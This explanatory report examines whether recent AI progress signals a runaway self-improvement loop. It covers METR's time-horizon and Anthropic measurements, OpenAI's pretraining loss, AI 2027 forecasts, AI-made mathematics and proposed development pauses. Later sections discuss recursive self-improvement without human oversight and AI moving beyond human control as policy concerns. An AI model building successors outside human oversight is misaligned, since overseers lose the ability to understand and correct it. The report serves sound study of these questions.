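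His data predate the AI systems now in use, but Cunningham and colleagues still found little sign of a strong economic loop when they reviewed the evidence in 2026. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. AI companies' revenue, by contrast, was roughly tripling each year, although investors still provided most of the money the companies spent.

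Nordhaus's tests and the survey are evidence against an economy-wide runaway that is already under way. They do not rule out a future runaway or a temporary acceleration, because software could improve rapidly inside AI companies before the rest of the economy changed much.

Political opposition could further slow the feedback loops that depend on new chips and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

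### Accelerations that die out

Even after a loop passes the threshold, several of these obstacles could bring it back below. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of AI development than others.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Progress in that process might accelerate sharply for a while, but even if it came to need no computing power, training as a whole would be only twice as efficient. If AI could improve processes that used 99 per cent of the computing power, the limit would be a hundredfold gain. In either case, the rapid progress ends unless AI starts to improve the remaining part, so this obstacle prevents a literal runaway but may permit a large acceleration.

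The same authors roughly estimated whether the main software loop had already passed the threshold. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many AI tests, and found that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent to reach the threshold. Staff at Anthropic had estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 per cent for each of the 16 points gained since early 2025, so the loop appeared to be below the threshold.

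That result could easily change. The 15 per cent threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the authors also list an estimate of ten times for AI development as a whole. With that figure, their formula gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, which the loop would already have passed. But they think the fourfold gain is very probably an overestimate, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent a point. They do, however, expect the gain per point to rise as AI improves.

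Burtsev models the whole course of a temporary acceleration. The model's central quantity, which resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, compares the research productivity gained from an improvement with the productivity lost because the next improvement is harder to find. Improvements multiply from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1.

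In Burtsev's main scenarios, the current type of AI has a fixed limit. The reproduction number can rise at first, as companies get better at turning AI's research into new systems, but it must fall towards zero near the limit. The table shows how long AI takes to become broadly competent, which Burtsev places halfway to the limit, and then far more capable, at 80 per cent of the way:

| Strength of feedback | Years to broad competence | Years to far greater ability | Years between the two |
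|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

At a strength of 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but feedback still makes the more capable systems arrive 22 years earlier. At a strength of 3, the number exceeds 1 only from about 11 to 30 per cent of the way to the limit, and never by more than about 6 per cent. This brief and barely noticeable period contributes to a lead that lasts after the amplification ends. At a strength of 15, AI passes both levels in a single burst, and the time between them shrinks from 72 years to less than six months.

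These figures are comparisons rather than forecasts, because Burtsev chose the baseline to match expert surveys that expected broadly competent AI around 2050 and had no measurements from which to set the strength of feedback. The model also assumes a fixed limit on ability, so it cannot test whether a literal runaway to infinite ability is possible. It does show that a feedback loop can die out and still carry AI most of the way to the limit. A new type of AI could then raise the limit and start another burst of growth.

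Burtsev also warns that fast progress does not prove that a loop has passed the threshold. More staff and computers can speed up research while the reproduction number stays below 1, and a loop that has only just passed 1 may look like ordinary progress for some time. Telling the two cases apart would require measuring over several development cycles how much each improvement in AI helps researchers make the next.

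## Does recent AI progress show the acceleration a runaway needs?

AI progress sped up in 2025 and 2026 on most published measures, but a single jump to a faster pace fits the figures about as well as the continuing acceleration that a runaway needs. AI's help with research probably accounts for much of the speed-up at the AI company Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check how much because the company has withheld most of the evidence.

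### Growth shapes in real data

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic graph. If the line bends upwards, the doubling time is getting shorter. It might keep shrinking, or it might shrink once and then stay constant.

The table gives the length of successive doublings, in months, for four quantities. The first grows exponentially, and the second does too, except for one jump after the fourth doubling. In the third, the nth doubling takes 70/(n + 9) months. In the fourth, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

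| Doubling | Exponential | One jump | Shrinking, no singularity | Shrinking by 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3rd | 7 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 5th | 7 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 10th | 7 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 20th | 7 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | no limit | 70 months |

In every column but the first, the later doublings are faster on average than the early ones. The last two columns are especially hard to tell apart, because their first five doublings take 29.6 and 28.7 months. Yet only the last column has a singularity. No finite record can confirm a singularity, so measurements can show at most whether the doublings keep getting shorter.

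### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then gives an AI system the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the system's chance of success on a task of any length. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. It measures how hard the tasks are for people, and the AI system may finish them much faster.

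In March 2025 the leading models had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with the roughly seven hours they would have reached at the old pace.

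This is strong evidence of a speed-up, but the two doubling times do not show that doublings are still getting shorter. The first is an average over six years, and METR has changed its tasks since then. In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) kept almost the same doubling time for the whole period since 2019, about 196 days, but cut its estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A change in the test can therefore shorten the measured doubling time by a fifth without any advance in AI. METR also warned that even the revised set had few tasks that the newest models could not do, which makes long horizons hard to measure.

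A rough check shows no sign that doubling times keep getting shorter. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode, cites a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. By that figure, the horizon doubled about 2.3 times in the eight months after March 2025, and about 2.5 times in the following twelve. Because METR changed its tasks, this comparison is too crude to contradict the 3.6-month estimate, but it suggests that most of the speed-up had happened by late 2025.

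The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tests of judgment in the November report. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but the 3.6-month doubling time does not apply to those tasks.

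Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it looked for acceleration on four measures of AI ability. Progress sped up on three of them, which all focus mainly on programming and mathematics, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth showed no acceleration, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it, which may be too little to detect one.

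### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Time horizons measure how good AI systems are, not what made them better. To investigate the cause for its other report that month, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

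The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

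METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The same calculation gives 1.1 for METR's lowest alternative estimate and 2.5 for its highest. METR thought that other causes had probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. One would expect AI's share to grow if a feedback loop were strengthening, but METR called its estimate of that share very uncertain.

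Growth in computing power is the obvious alternative explanation for the speed-up. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute could not account for the speed-up, but that the published version omits the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even those who saw the removed evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

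Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single large step, its model Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz thinks the company's unreleased models rule out that explanation. But the central estimate of 1.9 compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate afterwards, so it would be about the same whether the pace had doubled once or was still rising.

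Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

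The following month, the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI's contribution grew quickly during the autumn, or if AI had helped all along without changing the trend. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it included measurements and Kavukcuoglu's remark did not. The report also makes it harder to treat Anthropic's experience as typical of the industry.

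### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows the steepest acceleration of any of these measurements. Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how the loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of this value over all the tokens in a text, and a lower loss is better.

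Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the record of model losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November and proposed that AI companies use the measure to set shared safety limits. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability the models assigned to the correct token therefore rose from 37 to 40 to 47 per cent.

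In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for METR the pretraining loss of 13 models, which OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers use more computing power and data, one would expect progress to slow.

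However, the slow period was unusually slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it had fallen by 0.08 in roughly a year or less. The fast improvement of 2026 therefore followed an earlier fast improvement and a long pause.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, offers a detailed explanation of that pause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a model known as Spud, released around March 2026, almost exactly where METR's two lines meet. Computing power had also built up in the meantime, so OpenAI could carry out further large training runs in quick succession. gw presents this as the explanation to beat rather than as an established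 fact. It fits the timing well and requires no feedback from AI, so the sevenfold figure is weak evidence for a runaway.

The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspected the shape of the graph was an artefact, and that OpenAI admitted the sample of code was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which makes loss per token hard to compare, and it may not have corrected for this.

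Even a perfect record of loss would miss much of AI progress. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models but noted that loss does not depend on this second stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. AI therefore kept progressing during the long pause in the loss record, and the later acceleration in loss need not mean an equal acceleration in ability.

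Loss also cannot fall at a constant rate for long. At 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.76 to zero in about five years, which would mean predicting every token with certainty. A runaway would therefore have to appear in some other measure. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which models would reach about five or six months after 0.76 at the 2026 pace. He thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could begin as soon as 2027.

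### The AI 2027 curve

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. They then considered that the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. One of their supporting forecasts extended METR's time horizons using a mix of exponential growth and a super-exponential curve on which each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last.

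If the first doubling on that curve takes time T, all the doublings together take T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T. If that first doubling takes six months, the time horizon would become infinite 60 months after it starts. Written as a power law, the curve has a feedback exponent of about 1.15.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal challenged this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), arguing that there was little evidence for this particular curve, that it fitted past time horizons badly, and that it produced early dates almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start.

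An example supports the last objection. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and that AI needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, to replace human programmers. The curve reaches that horizon in 41 months if it starts from one hour, and in 55 months if it starts from one second. Starting with a horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore adds only 14 months, compared with 71 months under exponential growth. The forecast depends far more on the assumption that doubling times shrink than on the measured horizon.

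The objection about past data also has merit. The old estimate of a seven-month doubling time implies about ten doublings between 2019 and March 2025. If each doubling had taken 10 per cent less time than the one before, the doubling time would have fallen from about eleven months to just over four. METR's early data looked much more like steady exponential growth, with a possible speed-up in 2024.

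Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, which moved its dates later. He defended shrinking doubling times mainly with a conceptual argument. A system that could do tasks of any length as well as people would have an infinite time horizon, so if AI ever reaches that level, its horizon must at some point grow faster than an exponential. This is a fair reason to expect some faster-than-exponential growth, but an infinite time horizon does not mean infinite intelligence, and the argument does not establish when that growth would begin or that each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the last.

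Later measurements do not settle whether doubling times are shrinking. If the doubling that began in March 2025 took 4.5 months, shrinking doubling times would have led to 48 hours by November 2026, and steady doubling to 22. The measured 27 hours is closer to the steady figure. But if that first doubling took five months, the figures would be 29 hours for shrinking doubling times and 16 for steady doubling, so the measurement would be closer to the shrinking figure. A half-month difference in the starting pace is well within the uncertainty of METR's estimates.

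Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their later model used time horizons differently, to estimate how much effective compute AI would need before a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. They acknowledged two "huge weaknesses" in this approach. It was unclear what time horizon this would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about whether horizons should grow super-exponentially as effective compute increases, and the answer could change the forecast enormously.

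In August 2026 they therefore added other methods. Their favourite extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. They subtract 1 from the factor, so that no speedup counts as zero, and estimate how fast the remainder doubles. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. Two doublings raise it to 2, which means programmers work three times as fast. Coding uplift is closer to the feedback that matters, but the method still requires a guess about how much uplift would correspond to full automation of coding.

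### What do Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about?

METR's assessment of Anthropic led the AI 2027 group to change its forecasts. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario, provided that METR's estimates were right. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns a broad set of predictions and the second concerns a single part of the feedback loop.

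The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected the fastest progress, had given only even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

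These forecasts depend heavily on one assessment, which has a wide margin of error and little public evidence behind it. The forecasters had good reason to move their dates forward, because METR's staff had seen data that outsiders had not. But AI's help, estimated at 1.7-fold, would be much less remarkable if the true figure were close to 1.1.

Erdil, who co-wrote the study that found low returns to research in computer chess, expects a slower transition. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

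Erdil and Kokotajlo both expect rapid progress in 2027. Erdil thinks AI will by then be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. They disagree mainly about whether progress like this will soon become an explosion that carries AI past experts in every field. METR's findings on checkable tasks support Kokotajlo's view more than its findings on judgment do, because an explosion might stall if AI cannot choose good research directions.

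The two also disagree less than their dates suggest. Erdil gives an explosion a 20 per cent chance, or odds of one to four, so evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not would bring him to even odds. Patel reports that they agreed the difference was not huge and that society needs a plan in either case.

### One-off gains, spending or feedback

A one-off gain speeds up progress for a while, as developers exploit a new method's unused potential. Reinforcement learning is the best candidate for such a method. If it uses 1 per cent of a company's computing power, the company can expand it fifty-fold before it takes up half. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January revision, predicted for this reason that the fast growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate shows no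 such slowdown, but the predicted period has another year left.

Larger spending could also produce faster progress, and spending on AI can appear to accelerate even when no company's growth has sped up. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, the total grew faster without either company having to speed up. Hanson's sum of exponentials produces the same apparent acceleration in the history of the world economy.

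Developers can also inflate test scores by paying for more computing power on each task. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* includes a reader's suggestion for testing this by comparing how fast running costs and time horizons double. If costs double every three months and horizons every 3.6 months, each extra hour of horizon becomes more expensive, and developers may be buying progress they cannot afford to sustain.

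True feedback means that better AI itself makes the next improvement come sooner. METR's 80 per cent is an estimate of this effect and the best evidence so far that feedback has become substantial at one company. But if AI's contribution stopped growing at that level, progress would follow its old path at a faster speed, as in Ord's A(10t), and there would be no runaway.

The three explanations can also overlap. For example, spending is part of a feedback loop when it comes from AI revenue. Spending that depends on investors' hopes could stop even while AI continued to improve.

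### Data that would separate them

The most direct test would be several more quarters of Anthropic's index, including unreleased models. If the gain was a one-off, the index should keep rising at about its new pace or slow down. If feedback is strong enough for a runaway, the pace should keep increasing, even if computing power and staff grow no faster than before. Comparable figures from Google and OpenAI would show whether Anthropic is an exception.

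Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss plotted against the computing power used in training instead of the date, to separate the effect of spending more on computing from that of better methods. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as earlier ones, extra computing power explains the faster fall. If they lie well below it, OpenAI has found better algorithms or data. The plot would not show whether people or AI made the improvements, so OpenAI would also have to publish how much of the research AI had done.

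Growth in computing power may also have inflated estimates of the returns to research (r), so they need correcting for it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so companies should measure the gain from algorithms with the size of the run held constant.

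Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient. The company then uses the new algorithms to train a smaller model with 10^25 operations. Matching this smaller model with the old algorithms would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the new algorithms are 2.5 times as efficient when computing power is held constant.

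If research effort grew 2.4-fold in that year, as Tadepalli estimates research staff did, r would fall from about 1.4 to 1.05. Davidson thinks the correction is probably small, because companies likely measure their progress every few months, before their training runs have grown much. But with r this close to 1, even a small correction could change whether the model predicts a runaway. Davidson therefore asks companies to publish the results of these smaller runs.

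A company could measure the feedback directly by having comparable research teams work with different generations of AI, with the same computing power and time. If each new generation speeds up research by a larger factor than the last, the feedback is getting stronger. The projects would have to include choosing what to investigate as well as improving code against a fixed score, because METR's evidence of progress is weakest for AI's judgment.

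## Are people already failing to keep pace?

By December 2026, AI had produced at least one major piece of mathematics faster than people could understand it, although computers let people check the result within a day. People had more trouble keeping up with checks that depended on human judgment. People could still decide when to train new AI systems, but their attempts to slow development had little effect. Organisations were also slow to turn extra AI output into finished products.

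### Altman's "eve of the singularity"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast released on 6 December that "we are on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained the word as the point where AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow. Newsweek's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) described a turning point at which AI moves beyond human control and comprehension. Both explanations are close to the human-pace definition, but they are the journalists' wording, not Altman's.

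Altman's remarks fit the human-pace definition and Vinge's prediction horizon better than they fit the intelligence explosion. He asked how people are supposed to live through the singularity when AI can make discoveries so quickly. He expected inventions to arrive in an unpredictable order and said he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. But he described full recursive self-improvement as a button that companies had yet to push.

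His statement is weak evidence that the singularity is near. It rests largely on what he expects from the next generation of models, which his own company is developing, and he gave no measurable threshold. The four senses of keeping pace (understanding, checking, deciding and adapting) are easier to test.

### Understanding

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He published it only as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

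*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the proof came to more than 250,000 pages. Someone reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish. Two days after the release, nobody had yet understood the proof, according to *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge himself as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

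Other AI-assisted proofs were easier to follow. On the day of the release, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He put a proof about the equations for an ideal fluid first because people could read it, and the Riemann proof last.

Within days, volunteers removed about a fifth of the code from the Riemann proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the whole proof in about 76,000 lines, with a more readable edition of about 300,000. In the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, Jay (2026) estimates that the shorter edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 written pages.

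People can read a proof of that length, but they still need someone to explain its ideas. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years.

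The work also moved too fast for individual experts to keep up. The mathematician Paul-Olivier Dehaye had studied related questions about fifteen years earlier (*News from the front lines of AI disruption*, 2026). On 24 November he and his AI agents began building what he expected to be a much shorter version of the argument, but Anthropic's rewrite overtook them the next day. Contributors to the proof merged more than 6,000 changes in a week, with a peak rate of 460 an hour, or one every eight seconds, so nobody could have read them all as they arrived.

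Many mathematicians think a proof that nobody understands misses the point of mathematics. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said that solving them was only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They argued that AI companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as a benchmark.

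Tao had given an example eight days earlier. Mathematicians wanted to know whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth. Tao wrote that the answer would make little difference to practical work such as weather forecasting, where simulations are already well developed. He thought the problem mattered more as a source of new mathematics, and feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose.

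OpenAI announced a solution five days later. In *After Math*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. The comparison is imperfect because a game of chess is complete when one side wins, whereas mathematicians reuse the ideas in a proof. If they cannot extract those ideas, they lose much of the proof's value.

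In this sense, people had fallen behind at the frontier of mathematics by late 2026. But the evidence comes from one field, where AI is unusually strong, so it does not show that people are losing their understanding of technology in general.

### Checking

People could check the Riemann proof long before they could understand it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) recorded that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the release. One independently written checker accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

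The next day, volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four tests:

1. Experts had already confirmed that Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was right.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
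4. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The first test still requires human judgment. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the twenty-odd lines that state the theorems, including a more general version of the hypothesis. A computer can confirm that the code proves those lines, but a person has to confirm that they mean what mathematicians intend. People therefore had to read about twenty lines carefully instead of 17 million. In two places, replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" would make the general statement false.

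AI can also help people check one another's work. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same general hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours after Vakil posted it, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

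But a computer check covers only the formal proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the written one. The formal proof therefore gives no assurance that the written argument is right. Checking is also difficult because there are so many results. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, and by 12 November nobody had run the most stringent Lean tests on many of them.

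Most research papers contain no formal proof. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on moderators to decide which papers are suitable. It announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that it would limit each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, after the limit took effect, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

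A website that limits submissions doesn't have enough human attention to handle them all, so the cap is good evidence that people are under strain. It is weaker evidence that checking has failed, because some of the extra papers may be sound and useful.

The evidence from software is more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

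This result is evidence against the idea that faster work must overwhelm the people who check it. But if output doubles and the share of mistakes stays the same, the number of mistakes doubles too. A team that used to make 100 changes a month and reverse three would now make 200 and reverse six. Developers also reverse only the changes they notice are faulty, and a security flaw can stay hidden for years. The study covers only one company, so reviewers elsewhere may cope better or worse.

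Checking had therefore kept pace where a computer could do most of it. People who had to judge quality themselves were under strain, but the evidence does not show a general failure.

### Deciding

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No safety incident prompted the delay.

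The delay shows that people can still choose to postpone a major step in AI development, but it probably gained very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) reported a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thought this was slightly too low. Research continues during the six-week delay, so the company can start the postponed training run with better methods.

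Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a stronger measure, a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He used this term for AI models that build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Under his proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimated how far each waiting period would push back two milestones:

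| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

These estimates are very uncertain. The longer estimate assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. But Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so developers could make smaller improvements without waiting.

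A waiting period sets a minimum generation time. If every round of feedback had to include this wait, there could be no finite-time singularity, but progress could still be too fast for people to keep up with.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said in the December interview that the purpose was to ensure that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He added that things people cannot understand may also be harder to control. He did not think the limit had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter.

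Altman's proposal is in effect a policy of preventing the singularity in the human-pace sense. Its weakness is that nobody has fixed the limit. Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by pretraining loss, which misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit that rises with companies' confidence in their own safety measures might also never stop them from doing what they want.

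Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company was really slowing down. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false pause.

Competition also limits what one company can do. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that waited much longer could lose its lead without slowing the field. Landymore (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 days Amodei had called for.

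Amodei and the AI Futures Project both assume that people still have time to act. Amodei thinks a complete stop to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

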